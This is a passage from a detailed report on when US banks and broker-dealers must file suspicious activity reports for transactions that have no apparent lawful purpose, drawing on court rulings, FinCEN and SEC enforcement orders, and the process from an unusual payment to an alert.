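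On December 4, 2020, the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers New York, upheld the judgment in *United States Securities and Exchange Commission v. Alpine Securities Corporation*. The judges agreed that the SEC was enforcing its own rule rather than the BSA. They rejected Alpine's argument that Cote had applied the red flags mechanically, because she had ruled for Alpine wherever it raised a properly supported dispute about a particular report. They also found the penalty reasonable given the number of violations, and noted that Cote had already reduced it because of Alpine's finances.

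Alpine asked the Supreme Court to hear the case, with support from James Freis, a former director of FinCEN, and Charles Steele, a former deputy director. In *Brief of Former FinCEN Officials* (2021), they argued that Congress had given enforcement to the Treasury, and that the SEC had turned a power to examine firms into a power to punish them. They feared that other regulators would do the same, each with its own standards and penalties. The Court declined to hear the case in November 2021, which left the Second Circuit's decision in force without endorsing its reasoning.

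### What a firm must know or suspect

Alpine wanted the courts to judge it by what it had actually believed. The Second Circuit refused because "has reason to suspect" is an objective test. It quoted FinCEN's explanation that a firm must report a transaction if a reasonable broker-dealer in similar circumstances would have suspected, on the facts at the time, that it was subject to reporting. FinCEN had also said that its rules for banks used the same standard, so this part of the ruling should apply to banks too.

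The SEC therefore didn't have to show that Alpine knew of a crime, or even that anyone at Alpine had suspicions. A firm's good faith could affect the remedy but not whether it had broken the rule.

A related holding was that the SEC could win without proving fault, because neither the securities statute nor Rule 17a-8 requires it. This holding is less useful against a bank because it depends on securities law. When the Treasury seeks a civil penalty under the BSA itself, it must generally show willfulness or negligence. Freis and Steele objected to this difference because a missing report could cost a broker-dealer millions in an SEC case even if FinCEN might not have been able to win a penalty for the same report.

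### Reports that a firm later calls voluntary

The rule lets a firm report suspicious transactions even when it doesn't have to. Alpine claimed that it had filed many of its SARs voluntarily, and that it therefore couldn't have broken the law by leaving things out of those SARs.

Cote rejected this for almost all the reports. Alpine hadn't stated in any of them that it was filing voluntarily, and it couldn't identify any file in which an employee had considered the duty and decided that it didn't apply. In some narratives, Alpine wrote that it was filing because the deposit was potentially suspicious. Cote thought it reasonable to infer from the filings that Alpine had seen enough to require a report. The Second Circuit agreed that Alpine's general claim was too vague to need a trial.

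A SAR that is not marked as voluntary is evidence that the firm had to file it, but doesn't settle the question by itself. Cote left the question for trial where the report stated no suspicion and the SEC had no other red flag. A bank that files out of caution would therefore do well to say in the report that it is filing voluntarily and to keep a note of its reasons.

Written reasons could also help a bank that decides not to file. Alpine argued that a firm should weigh red flags against "green flags", meaning facts that make a transaction look innocent. Cote objected that Alpine, apart from a few exceptions, had no evidence of having done so, but she didn't say that the approach was wrong in principle.

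### The Fourth Amendment argument

Alpine also argued for a higher threshold, based on the reasonable suspicion police need under the Fourth Amendment to briefly detain someone without a warrant. Under Alpine's version, the SEC would have to identify "specific and articulable" facts suggesting that someone was involved in a definable criminal activity, and past wrongdoing or a pending lawsuit wouldn't count.

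This would have narrowed the reporting duty considerably. A bank that couldn't name the crime it suspected would rarely have had to file, and the clause would have been almost useless.

Cote saw no reason to apply a rule about detaining people to a regulated firm's duty to send information to the government. She wrote that the SAR system lets law enforcement watch activity before anyone has decided it is unlawful. She also relied on the SAR form, which asks about related litigation and offers broad categories such as "securities fraud". The form also has a box marked "other", which a firm would not need if it had to identify a definable crime before filing.

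Cote drew a comparison with whistleblower law, which protects employees who report misconduct at a public company if they reasonably believe that it broke federal law, even if the facts don't definitively match any one statute. Those employees must still believe that a law was broken. Cote decided that a firm needn't identify the crime, but she didn't consider whether it must report when nothing suggests a crime.

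### What the case leaves open for banks

The SEC's test was based on the broker-dealer rule's trigger for transactions that use the firm "to facilitate criminal activity". The bank rule has no such trigger. Cote summarized Alpine's duty as having to file "when it had reason to suspect criminal activity". Her 2019 opinion set out only the trigger for facilitating crime and left out the clause. The Second Circuit listed transactions with no business or apparent lawful purpose among those a firm must report, but it omitted the customer limb and the explanation condition and did not discuss what the purpose limb means.

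Cote asked about crime because the trigger she was applying mentions it, so her phrase doesn't define the clause. The SEC's win also doesn't show that a missing explanation is enough, because Alpine's customers were acting in ways typical of a well-known kind of fraud, and several had been in trouble with the authorities. The consulting company's bank can see a growing balance and many small payments, but no comparable history of fraud.

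In *California Pacific Bank v. FDIC* (2018), the Ninth Circuit held that substantial evidence supported the FDIC's finding that the bank should have filed a SAR. It also held that the BSA and its rules weren't unconstitutionally vague. According to the National Law Review, the bank received grand jury subpoenas in 2011 and 2012 about customers, some of whom prosecutors later charged with espionage and misappropriating trade secrets. The bank found suspicious activity in their accounts but decided not to file. A grand jury's interest in a customer is a strong hint of crime, so the ruling offers little guidance on an account where the only problem is that nobody can explain the money.

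### The limit in the statute

FinCEN can require SARs only to the extent that 31 USC 5318(g)(1) allows. That statute lets the Treasury make financial institutions report a suspicious transaction "relevant to a possible violation of law or regulation". The bank rule repeats those words in its opening sentence, but the clause has no equivalent. The clause can be reconciled with the statute in two ways.

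On the proxy reading, a missing purpose or an unexpected transaction is a sign of possible lawbreaking, because criminals often move money in ways that make no sense for an honest customer. The bank doesn't have to identify a violation. But if it knows the conduct is lawful and has no bearing on anyone else's violation, the statute doesn't allow FinCEN to demand a report, however odd the transaction.

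Under the no-explanation reading, the lack of a reasonable explanation is enough to make a violation possible, because a bank that can't say why a transaction happened can't rule out a crime. Every transaction that meets the clause therefore also satisfies the statute, and the bank doesn't have to consider separately whether a violation is possible.

The two readings usually lead to the same result. Under both, the bank must report the retired teacher's $48,000 if nobody can explain it, but need not if she shows that she inherited it.

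The two readings give different results when a bank knows that money is lawful but can't see any point in what the customer does with it. Suppose the consulting company has shown its bank where its income comes from. Its AI agent then moves $6,000 back and forth between the company's two accounts at that bank every day for a week. The owner can't explain the transfers, and the bank can't find a reason for them. Nobody else receives the money, and nothing is hidden from the bank. The bank needn't report the transfers under the proxy reading if it can rule out a violation, but it must under the no-explanation reading, since pointless transfers might, for example, be meant to inflate the company's turnover before it applies for a loan.

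### Testing the readings against the text

The strongest argument for the proxy reading is that the statute requires a transaction to be both suspicious and relevant to a possible violation. If every unexplained transaction automatically met both requirements, Congress could have written only "suspicious transaction". Courts try to avoid interpretations that make part of a statute redundant.

Supporters of the no-explanation reading can reply that the extra words still describe what makes a transaction suspicious, and that they are easy to satisfy. The transaction need only be relevant to a possible violation of any law or regulation, including one that carries no criminal penalty, and the violation could be somebody else's. A legal payment can meet this test, for example if it helps to show that the recipient runs an unlicensed business.

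This reply shows that the threshold is low, but some facts must still connect the transaction, even weakly, to a possible violation. If ignorance alone were enough, a bank could create a possible violation by knowing less about its customer.

The rule's structure supports the no-explanation reading more than the statute does. After the opening sentence about possible violations, the rule provides that a transaction "requires reporting" if it meets the listed conditions, without telling the bank to check again for a possible violation. FinCEN may have decided in advance that transactions meeting those conditions are relevant to a possible violation. That is a plausible account of FinCEN's intent, but FinCEN can't remove a statutory limit by assuming it has been met.

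Statements about the purpose of SARs do not settle how far the clause reaches. In 2002, as in 1996, FinCEN refused to limit reporting to transactions that firms could definitively link to wrongdoing, but that refusal is consistent with requiring a possible link. Freis and Steele quoted the clause in their brief, then described SARs as identifying signs of possible crime, which investigators use as leads. That description fits the proxy reading well, though they were explaining why SARs are secret rather than interpreting the clause's scope.

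### What the provision on voluntary reports adds

The same rule lets an institution voluntarily report a suspicious transaction that it believes is relevant to a possible violation. This suggests that compulsory reports are also limited to transactions relevant to a possible violation. It would be strange if a bank had to believe there was a possible violation before it could file voluntarily, but had to file under the clause even when it believed there was none.

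The difference in wording also supports the opposite argument, that the clause can require a report even when the bank has formed no view about possible lawbreaking. The provision on voluntary reports depends on what the institution believes about a violation. The clause depends on purpose, expectations and explanations, and doesn't mention any such belief. If the drafters had wanted banks to form a view about possible lawbreaking before every compulsory report, they could have used the same words in both places.

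The objective test largely resolves this. A compulsory report can't depend on what the bank believes, but it can depend on whether the facts would lead a reasonable bank to think a violation possible. The provision therefore supports the proxy reading, but only modestly, because it has an effect under either reading, such as covering transactions below $5,000.

### The 2026 real estate cases

Two district courts recently disagreed about the same statutory words. In 2024, FinCEN issued a rule requiring professionals involved in home sales to report most transfers of homes to companies or trusts when no regulated lender had financed the purchase. The duty applied even when nothing about the sale looked suspicious, and took effect on March 1, 2026.

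The court in *Fidelity* upheld the rule. According to Katten's *How Courts Are Clashing Over FinCEN Real Estate Rule*, the court held that suspicion needn't be individualized. FinCEN could treat the whole category of purchases as suspicious based on what it had learned from earlier orders requiring reports of similar purchases in particular areas.

On March 19, 2026, the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Texas struck down FinCEN's nationwide real estate reporting rule in *Flowers Title Companies, LLC v. Bessent*. According to CSH Law's *Federal Court Vacates FinCEN's Nationwide Real Estate Reporting Rule*, the court did so by giving effect to every word of the provision on suspicious transactions. WRE News' *Judge Strikes Down FinCEN Rule Aimed at Money Laundering in Real Estate* quotes Judge Jeremy Kernodle's finding that FinCEN had failed to show how the real estate sales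 covered by the rule "are categorically 'suspicious.'"

The clause is much easier to defend than the real estate rule because it applies to a particular transaction after the bank has looked at the facts, and an innocent explanation removes the duty to report. Even a judge who agreed with *Flowers* could uphold it. But the Texas court's method supports the proxy reading, because a judge who gives effect to every word must give the words "relevant to a possible violation" some meaning.

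A bank could also cite *Flowers* if a regulator tried to use the clause to require reports on whole categories of customers. A demand to report every new one-person company whose balance grew quickly would face the same objection, since many such companies are simply doing well. *Fidelity* would better support the regulator, and neither decision binds other courts.

### How much weight FinCEN's view carries

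For many years, courts often accepted a federal agency's reasonable interpretation of an unclear statute or of its own unclear regulations. The Supreme Court has since cut back both kinds of deference, so a court today would give less weight to FinCEN's view of what the clause means or how far the statute goes.

Under *Kisor v. Wilkie* (2019), a court must use all the ordinary tools of interpretation before it calls a regulation ambiguous. Even then, it defers to the agency's interpretation only if that interpretation is reasonable, is the agency's official position, draws on the agency's expertise and reflects considered judgment.

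In March 2018, before *Kisor*, Cote applied a lower standard for deferring to agency guidance. She reasoned that the SAR rule was broad enough to be interpreted in several ways, so FinCEN's guidance was binding if it was reasonable and consistent. After *Kisor*, breadth isn't enough, because a rule can cover many situations and still have a clear meaning. The Second Circuit heard the appeal after *Kisor*, but its footnote on that case dealt with the SEC's Rule 17a-8, which it found unambiguous. On FinCEN's guidance, the court said that Cote had interpreted the documents independently.

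*Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024) overruled *Chevron*, the 1984 decision under which courts accepted an agency's permissible interpretation of an ambiguous statute. Judges must now decide for themselves what the statute means. The Second Circuit had used *Chevron* to uphold Rule 17a-8, but *Loper Bright* didn't automatically undo earlier holdings of that kind, so the decision against Alpine remains good precedent in that circuit.

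FinCEN still has discretion, because Congress wrote that the Treasury "may require" reports and *Loper Bright* lets an agency make choices that Congress has delegated to it. FinCEN can decide which suspicious transactions banks must report, set a minimum amount and describe the signs that matter. But judges decide where the delegated power ends, and "relevant to a possible violation of law or regulation" most naturally reads as setting that limit.

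An agency's view can still persuade a court, especially if the agency adopted it soon after the statute passed and has kept to it. FinCEN wrote the clause within four years of the 1992 Act and has barely changed it, which should help defend the clause itself. This history supports the no-explanation reading less, because the bank regulators told banks in 1996 that suspicious activity had to relate to money laundering or BSA violations, as the first section described. That position is closer to the proxy reading.

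The proxy reading is the better interpretation of the statute, and a court is more likely to adopt it now that courts defer less to agencies. A court could do so without striking anything down, by reading the clause together with the rule's opening sentence. That would help a bank that had established that a puzzling transaction was lawful and unconnected with any violation, but it would do little for a bank that merely had no evidence of crime, because a violation would still be possible.

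## How regulators interpret and enforce the clause

Courts have said little about the clause, so banks learn what it requires mostly from regulators. Regulators consistently say that a bank may have to report a transaction even if it hasn't identified a crime. But when they penalize firms for failing to file reports, the transactions they cite nearly always show some sign of crime as well as lacking an explanation.

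### What examiners look for

The FFIEC manual repeats the clause almost word for word and doesn't define a business purpose or a reasonable explanation. It calls the decision to file "an inherently subjective judgment", so examiners should focus on whether the bank has an effective process for making that judgment. They should review individual decisions mainly to test that process. If a bank followed its own procedures and decided not to file, examiners shouldn't criticize it unless the failure to file is significant or there is evidence of bad faith.

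Two banks could therefore review the consulting company, reach opposite decisions and both pass an examination. This protection is limited because the manual doesn't define a significant failure and guides bank examiners rather than courts. In *SEC v. Alpine Securities*, the judges asked what a reasonable firm would have suspected, not whether Alpine had followed its procedures.

Banks don't have to confirm that a crime occurred, but they should choose the categories on the SAR form that best describe the activity. One category is a transaction with no apparent economic, business or lawful purpose, so a bank can report under the clause without naming a crime. Under the manual, banks should tick "other" only when no category fits.

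A red flag obliges a bank to review the activity, but not necessarily to report it. The manual applies this even to a grand jury subpoena, which should lead the bank to review the customer's account but doesn't by itself require a SAR. If the bank files one, it should not mention the subpoena and should report only the facts that make the transactions suspicious.

The manual also acknowledges that no bank can detect and report every potentially illicit transaction. Banks should record their specific reasons for filing or not filing, in any form they choose. However, the agencies' October 2025 FAQs are the latest guidance on documenting a decision not to file.

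### Money passing through UBS in 2018

The SEC's *In the Matter of UBS Financial Services Inc* (2018) relies more heavily on the purpose clause than any other enforcement order. UBS Financial Services is the American brokerage arm of the Swiss bank UBS, and its accounts also let customers write checks, wire money and transfer it between accounts.

The case concerned a UBS branch in San Diego that mainly served customers living abroad. Between January 2011 and March 2013, those customers moved more than $9 billion through nearly 6,000 accounts. The SEC gave five examples of transfers that UBS should have reported. In one, an offshore company received large wires, mostly in round sums, several times a week. It either wired the money to related companies or moved it to its owner's UBS account, from which he sent it to other financial institutions. Several million dollars moved this way, and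 neither the company nor its owner used the accounts to buy or sell securities.

The SEC concluded that customers were using UBS accounts to move money between other institutions "with no business or apparent lawful purpose". Nobody had explained why the money needed to go through a broker. The SEC left the customer limb out of its summary of the reporting rule, so this part of the case had to rest on the purpose limb.

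Another example shows that knowing the source of money may not be enough. An offshore company received wires from its own businesses and spread the money among family members' accounts, and the relatives then sent it to accounts elsewhere that had common owners. The SEC faulted a UBS analyst who reviewed the account for concentrating on where the money came from and not asking why it kept moving in the same pattern. If the consulting company's AI agent began passing money through a series of accounts, its customers' invoices wouldn't explain those transfers.

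UBS missed much of this because its alerts were too narrow. One flagged accounts that received at least $100,000 in internal transfers and sent out 90% of the money within five days, so it didn't catch money that arrived by wire and left by internal transfer. When other alerts went off, analysts sometimes closed them after looking only at the transaction that had triggered them, not the longer pattern.

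The SEC noted that the transfers matched UBS's own list of money-laundering red flags and that some customers lived in countries UBS considered sensitive, but it didn't identify an underlying crime or find that any of the money came from crime. UBS paid the SEC $5 million without admitting or denying the findings. In its public summary, the SEC described suspected fraud and the lack of an apparent lawful purpose as alternative grounds for reporting, which suggests that it considered the second sufficient by itself.

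### The larger penalty in 2026

FinCEN had also penalized UBS in 2018, mainly for weaknesses in its anti-money-laundering program. UBS told FinCEN then that it expected to have automated monitoring of foreign-currency wires by mid-2019. It didn't start the monitoring until 2021, and the system missed some wires until late 2022, partly because staff had shortened a label from "FX RECEIVED" to "FX RCVD", which kept the relevant wires from reaching it.

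In August 2026, FinCEN imposed a $125 million penalty on UBS Financial Services, the largest it has ever imposed on a broker-dealer. *In the Matter of UBS Financial Services Inc* (2026) covers more than 61,500 poorly monitored wires worth over $10.5 billion. UBS admitted FinCEN's account of the facts. FinCEN credited $48 million that UBS owed other regulators and may waive another $15 million if UBS spends it on reviewing and improving its program. The amount mostly reflects a repeated monitoring failure, so it doesn't indicate what a single unexplained transaction might cost a firm.

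The order contains several examples of transactions without a good explanation. FinCEN numbered the customers instead of naming them.

Customer 7, a company, sent or received wires worth more than $1.6 million in 2019 and 2020. UBS did not report them until February 2024, when it wrote that the business reason was unclear, that it didn't know how the company was connected to the other parties, and that payments to various third parties might be meant to conceal illicit assets. Mexican prosecutors had charged the company's principals with tax fraud and laundering money taken from a government fund.

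Those prosecutors did not announce their warrants until December 2020, after most or all of the wires had gone through. At the time of the transfers, the lack of a business reason may have been the best warning UBS had. UBS would have needed the clause, or something close to it, to report the wires within 30 days, even though the charges make the case look like one about crime.

Customer 8 deposited more than his stated net worth. He also sold holdings in a money market fund, moved the cash through two currency accounts and put it back into the same fund. UBS eventually reported more than $57 million of his activity over four years. Mexico had issued a warrant for his arrest in 2021 on suspicion of laundering money for a criminal network.

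FinCEN also criticized UBS for closing alerts without answering the questions that had raised them. A UBS investigator looked into wires to a Venezuelan financial institution, chiefly because UBS didn't know who had sent them. The investigator asked the branch, got no reply and never identified the senders. Under the clause, a bank can't treat an unanswered question as a reasonable explanation for a transaction.

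### The professor and the defunct bank

The SEC's *In the Matter of UBS Financial Services Inc* (2026) imposed a separate $20 million penalty. One of its examples comes closer than anything else in these UBS cases to applying the customer limb alone.

A professor opened accounts in 2008 while working at an American university and later moved to Russia to join a university there. Between August 2014 and February 2022, he transferred about $2.3 million to UBS from accounts in his own name at the Russian branch of an American institution. UBS's records still gave his American job as the source of his wealth. The SEC concluded that the transfers didn't fit his profile and that UBS should have reported some of them earlier.

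Neither the SEC nor FinCEN accused him of a crime. His new employer was indirectly connected to a Russian whom the US later sanctioned, and FinCEN noted that the FBI had publicly raised national security concerns about the university. These facts made the transfers more sensitive, but they don't show that he earned the money illegally.

UBS did have an explanation for the transfers. Its analysts closed the alerts they set off after discovering that the customer worked for the Russian university. A senior academic could plausibly save about $300,000 a year from salary and other income, and the SEC didn't explain why his job wasn't a reasonable explanation. It objected that UBS never reconciled the new information with his profile. Updating the profile would have raised his risk rating and led to closer checks.

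A bank that accepts an explanation should therefore follow up on what it implies. If the consulting company's owner says that an AI agent now does all the work, the bank can't sensibly clear an alert on that basis while its records still describe an ordinary one-person consultancy. When FinCEN announced the larger penalty, it similarly warned firms against merely "papering" over apparent risks.

The SEC gave two other examples. In one, UBS failed to record that a new customer had worked in Russia, and prosecutors later charged him with violating US sanctions. In the other, an investment adviser opened a UBS account for a regional bank that no longer existed. UBS discovered this during its checks but didn't stop the adviser from placing 47 trades worth more than $1.4 million. A defunct bank wouldn't normally be expected to trade securities. UBS decided in 2022 that someone had set up the account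 under false pretenses, so this example involves suspected deception as well as activity that didn't fit the customer.

### Cases against banks and other firms

FinCEN fined Shinhan Bank America $15 million in September 2023. According to *FinCEN Issues a $15 Million Dollar Civil Penalty Against Shinhan Bank America* (2023), a post on the law firm Ballard Spahr's blog Money Laundering News, FinCEN sampled the bank's transactions and found some that the bank should have reported because they had no apparent lawful purpose or didn't fit the customer. These included large deposits by people who had said they were unemployed.

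Unemployed people can have savings, inheritances or generous relatives, so the deposits weren't proof of wrongdoing. The bank's software was poorly suited to spotting the mismatch between deposits and stated employment, because it compared each customer's activity with the previous 90 days instead of with what the customer had told the bank. Analysts also closed some alerts without considering whether the new activity was reasonable, because the bank had already filed a report on the customer.

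Prosecutors indicted another Shinhan customer, a cosmetic surgeon, for manslaughter after a patient died, and he also faced a malpractice suit. Over roughly the next year, he moved about $2.7 million between personal, business and investment accounts, apparently to hide his assets. The bank didn't report the transfers until at least a year after they ended. Ballard Spahr's lawyers questioned whether banks are well placed to detect people hiding assets from spouses or creditors, since doing so takes detailed knowledge of a customer's finances.

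FinCEN called Shinhan's violations willful and noted that the bank had known of its deficiencies as early as 2015. It linked the late reports as a group to tax evasion, public corruption and money laundering, but that link may not apply to the unemployed customers' deposits.

The 2022 case against USAA Federal Savings Bank is also relevant to the customer limb. According to Mondaq's *OCC and FinCEN Issue $200 Million in Penalties for BSA/AML Violations*, FinCEN imposed a $140 million penalty after the bank filed at least 3,873 SARs late. The bank also failed to notice when customers used personal accounts for business. Steady customer payments make sense for a shop's account but not for one opened to receive a salary. Here, too, FinCEN linked some of the accounts to apparent criminal activity.

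Cryptocurrency cases clarify the clause less than one might expect. ABA Banking Journal's *FinCEN penalizes crypto firm for BSA violations* (2025) reports that in December 2025 FinCEN fined Paxful, a former cryptocurrency trading platform, $3.5 million. According to Mondaq's *FinCEN Imposes $3.5 Million Civil Penalty Against Paxful for BSA Violations*, Paxful had no mechanism for identifying and reporting suspicious activity and knew that criminals were exploiting its trade in prepaid gift cards. When a firm reports nothing, regulators have little reason to work out which of its transactions lacked a purpose.

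According to Blockworks' *TD Bank failed to disclose ‘suspicious’ crypto transactions*, TD Bank sent more than $420 million on behalf of an unnamed group of customers to a Colombian institution offering cryptocurrency services. FinCEN faulted the bank for not reporting the group's activity. These transfers were a small part of the case, in which TD paid FinCEN $1.3 billion and pleaded guilty to conspiring to launder money.

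In a more recent case against the broker-dealer Canaccord Genuity, FinCEN's *Canaccord Consent Order No 2026 01* (2026) quotes the clause in full, including the customer limb. Paul, Weiss' *FinCEN, the SEC and FINRA Assess an $80 Million Penalty* describes one episode in which the SEC suspended trading in a stock because of "unusual and unexplained market activity". Canaccord later resumed trading the stock, apparently without reviewing its own part in that activity. Someone at the firm recommended filing a SAR, but the firm never did. The SEC's findings also covered pump-and-dump schemes and thinly traded stocks in which one or a few traders accounted for much of the volume.

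### Whether the clause has stood alone

The table compares the examples that tell most about the clause.

| Example | What lacked an explanation | Sign of crime |
|---|---|---|
| UBS, San Diego branch | Money passing through brokerage accounts without any trading | Resembled laundering, but no crime identified |
| UBS, Customer 7 | Wires to parties with no known connection to the company | Fraud and laundering charges in Mexico |
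| UBS, Customer 8 | Circular transfers, and deposits above his stated net worth | Arrest warrant for laundering |
| UBS, the professor | Transfers from Russia that didn't match his profile | None alleged |
| Shinhan, unemployed customers | Large deposits without a known income | None reported for these deposits |
| Shinhan, the surgeon | $2.7 million moved among various accounts | Indictment, and apparent hiding of assets |
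| Canaccord | Trading in a stock that the SEC had suspended | Part of a case about suspected market manipulation |

Regulators have enforced the clause's standard without identifying a crime, most clearly in the 2018 UBS case. But each of these cases involved more than harmless-looking transactions that nobody could explain. Other factors included a pattern that launderers commonly use, a connection to a high-risk country, a criminal charge, or a compliance system that had failed for years.

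This fits the proxy reading, under which a missing explanation matters because it may point to a violation. The 2026 UBS order gives that reading some further support. In it, FinCEN wrote that firms must report "suspicious transactions relevant to a possible violation of law or regulation" and then used the clause to help define "suspicious". On that wording, a transaction that meets the clause seems to need reporting only if it is also relevant to a possible violation. But FinCEN was summarizing the rule in a settled case and may not have meant to decide the point.

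The pattern is also weaker evidence than it looks, because regulators choose which cases to bring and which examples to publish. They have good reason to choose cases in which the customer turned out to be a criminal, since those show why the missing reports mattered. A bank can't infer from the pattern that it may ignore unexplained transactions until it sees a sign of crime. That sign may appear only after the reporting deadline, as it did with Customer 7.

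Missing a single report also differs from the failures in these orders. For a willful failure to file, FinCEN can impose a penalty of up to $71,545 or the amount of the transaction, whichever is larger, with a cap of $286,184. "Willful" here includes recklessness. If FinCEN treated the consulting company's receipts as one combined transaction, its bank could owe at most $286,184 for one missing report. A willful failure to maintain an adequate program can cost up to $71,545 a day, or about $26 million a year. The bank therefore risks a larger penalty by having no working process than by making one debatable decision.

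### Advisories and key terms

FinCEN also makes the clause more specific before problems arise by publishing advisories and alerts on particular crimes. In a typical one, FinCEN explains how a scheme works, lists red flags and asks banks to include a key term in any related SAR. Investigators can then search FinCEN's database for that term instead of reading every report about, say, unusual wires.

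Banks use some of these terms far more often than others. JD Supra's *FinCEN Round Up*, which covers fiscal year 2022, counts 19,395 SARs that referred to FinCEN's advisory on the financial exploitation of older people and 923 that referred to its alert on Russian sanctions evasion. The gap may partly reflect how common each problem is and how easily banks can recognize it.

A FinCEN advisory doesn't change the reporting rule. Its red flags help a bank decide whether a transaction has an innocent explanation, but FinCEN normally adds that no single flag is decisive. A bank that overlooks a published red flag will still find it harder to argue that it had no reason to suspect anything.

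On November 13, 2024, FinCEN issued an alert about deepfakes, which are realistic fake images, video or audio made with AI. Since 2023, it had received more reports of criminals using them to get past banks' identity checks. Typically, a criminal generates or alters a photograph for an identity document, combines it with stolen or invented personal details, and opens an account under that identity. The criminal can then use the account to receive and move money from scams or check fraud.

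Most of the alert's red flags concern the customer's identity:

- a photo that looks altered, or doesn't match the customer's stated age
- identity documents that contradict each other
- suspicious technical problems during a live video check
- a location or device that doesn't fit the customer's documents
- answers to the bank's questions that detection software flags as AI-written

One red flag is a new account, or one with little history, that makes many payments in quick succession, sends large volumes to risky payees such as gambling sites or cryptocurrency exchanges, or has many rejected or reversed payments. A bank that suspects deepfake fraud should include the term "FIN-2024-DEEPFAKEFRAUD" in the SAR.

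Identity problems weaken any explanation the customer gives for a transaction, though they don't make the transaction purposeless. If a new customer says his $20,000 came from selling a boat, the bank has much less reason to believe him once it finds his face in an online gallery of AI-generated portraits.

The consulting company would show some of the alert's warning signs. Its account is new and busy, and detection software may flag the replies if its AI agent answers the bank for the owner. But the company has no risky payees, and the flag for AI-written answers has become less useful as ordinary customers use AI to write their messages. The owner could largely remove the concern by proving who she is and telling the bank about the agent.

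The alert describes AI as a way to deceive a bank about its customer. Neither the alert nor the enforcement orders above address an agent that a verified customer has openly put in charge of an account. The clause itself doesn't distinguish between payments chosen by a person and those chosen by a program.

### Activity that is explained but still reportable

FinCEN's 2014 guidance on marijuana, which the FFIEC manual still cites, shows that a good explanation doesn't always remove a bank's need to report. Several states had legalized marijuana sales while federal law still prohibited them. A licensed shop had an obvious business purpose, made the deposits its bank expected and could explain each one, so the bank had no reason to report it under the clause.

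The bank had to report anyway, because the rule's first trigger covers money from illegal activity and has no explanation condition. FinCEN stated that this duty applied whatever state law allowed. To keep routine reports apart from more serious ones, it created three labels:

- "Marijuana Limited", if the bank reasonably believed that the shop was following state law and not touching any of the Justice Department's enforcement priorities, such as sales to minors
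- "Marijuana Priority", if the bank believed that the shop was breaking state law or raising one of those priorities
- "Marijuana Termination", if the bank decided to close the account in order to maintain an effective anti-laundering program

A limited report briefly identified the business and stated that the bank was filing only because the business dealt in marijuana, and that the bank had found nothing else suspicious. In effect, FinCEN required banks to report these customers even when the banks fully understood their activity.

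Congress legalized hemp in late 2018, and a year later FinCEN and the bank regulators told banks that they no longer had to file suspicious-activity reports on customers merely for growing it lawfully. The business was no easier to explain than before, and only its legal status had changed.

Using an AI agent to run a business isn't in itself a federal crime, so a bank has no reason to report every AI-run account on that basis. A reasonable explanation for the consulting company's transactions can still remove the bank's duty to report them under the clause.

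The marijuana guidance also included red flags about the amount of money a business took in, such as a shop earning far more than its local competitors or depositing more cash than it reported for tax purposes. The shop's license explained why it had marijuana revenue, but not why it had so much. Likewise, the use of an AI agent may explain how a consultancy with one owner can serve hundreds of clients at little cost, but the bank would still need some reason to believe that those clients paid the firm $896,000 for consulting.

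## How a bank gets from an unusual payment to a report

Suppose a caterer with two employees opens a business account and tells her bank to expect about $20,000 a month from local customers. The following June she receives $62,000, including a single $42,000 transfer from a company in another state that had never paid her before.

Her case could pass through five steps. According to the FFIEC manual, a large bank may have whole departments for some of these steps, while one employee at a small bank may handle several.

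| Step | What comes in | What comes out |
|---|---|---|
| Account opening | The customer's answers and documents | A record of her business and expected transactions |
| Monitoring | That record, her transactions and figures for similar customers | An alert |
| Review | The alert, the bank's files, outside searches and her answers | A closed alert, or findings and a recommendation |
| Decision | The findings and recommendation | A choice to file or not |
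| Filing | The facts of the case | A SAR |

### The expected-activity profile

A customer's expected-activity profile is the bank's record of what she does and what transactions it should therefore see. Banks have had a duty to gather this information since May 2018 under FinCEN's customer due diligence (CDD) rule. A bank must learn enough about each customer to understand the nature and purpose of the relationship. It must also watch for suspicious transactions and, depending on the risk, keep its information up to date. If the customer is a company, the bank must normally identify anyone who owns 25% or more of it.

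FFIEC's *Customer Due Diligence*, another part of the examiners' manual, says banks should use this record as a baseline for the transactions a customer would "normally be expected to engage in". That wording comes from the clause's customer limb.

FinCEN explained in *Frequently Asked Questions Regarding Customer Due Diligence (CDD) Requirements* (2020) that banks don't have to ask every customer what transactions to expect. If a customer seems low-risk, the bank can often use the type of customer and account as its baseline. The consulting company's profile might therefore contain little more than the words "software consulting".

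For riskier customers, the manual suggests asking about the source of their money, total sales, expected domestic and international transactions, and major customers and suppliers. With a list of the caterer's main customers, her bank might recognize the $42,000 payment immediately instead of having to investigate it from scratch when the alert arrives.

Mistakes are easy to make at this step. A new business owner can only guess at her future sales, and a bank employee might record a caterer as a restaurant. Profiles also go out of date, because FinCEN doesn't require updates on a fixed schedule. The bank must update a profile when its normal monitoring turns up a change that affects the customer's risk. If the caterer switches from birthday parties to corporate events, the bank may not find out until a payment looks wrong.

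### Changes to customer due diligence in 2026

On November 17, 2026, FinCEN proposed changes to the CDD rule. They concern how banks identify a company's owners, not what transactions they should expect from it. According to WilmerHale's *FinCEN Proposes Revisions to Beneficial Owner Information Collection* (2026), the proposal would:

- make permanent an existing exemption, so that banks needn't collect ownership information again each time a company opens another account
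- confirm that banks may ask about an owner's immigration status and work authorization where other risk factors justify it
- stop banks from accepting an individual taxpayer identification number, which the tax authorities issue to people who can't get a Social Security number, as a substitute for one

Comments are due by January 19, 2027. WilmerHale's lawyers welcome the first change because collecting the same information repeatedly has little value. They consider the other two politically controversial and warn that Congress, the states or a later administration may scrutinize banks' reasons for asking about immigration.

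None of this would help a bank judge whether the caterer's $42,000 made sense. An earlier proposal, from April 2026, would treat due diligence as part of a bank's internal controls instead of a separate "pillar" of its program, according to Venable's *Federal Regulators Propose Major Reforms to AML Requirements* (2026). That seems likely to change how banks organize the work more than what they ask customers.

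In August 2026, FinCEN permanently exempted US companies from reporting their owners to the federal government (Morrison Foerster, *The Anti-Money Laundering Quarterly*, 2026). Banks therefore can't rely on federal records to check what a US company tells them about its owners.

### How software produces an alert

Some cases start when a teller notices something odd or the police ask about a customer. Staff at smaller banks may also review lists of large wires and cash deposits. Large banks usually rely on software as well. Some of it applies fixed rules, and some adapts to a customer's history or compares her with similar customers.

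*Towards Artificial Intelligence Enabled Financial Crime Detection* (2021) describes a simple statistical rule by Khan and colleagues that flags a transaction if its amount or frequency differs from the average by more than a set margin. A bank can express that margin in standard deviations, which measure how widely the figures spread around the average.

The numbers in this example are illustrative. The caterer's bank compares her with 10,000 small food businesses. Their mean monthly receipts are $20,000, and the standard deviation is $10,000. The bank puts its threshold three standard deviations above the mean:

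> $20,000 + (3 × $10,000) = $50,000

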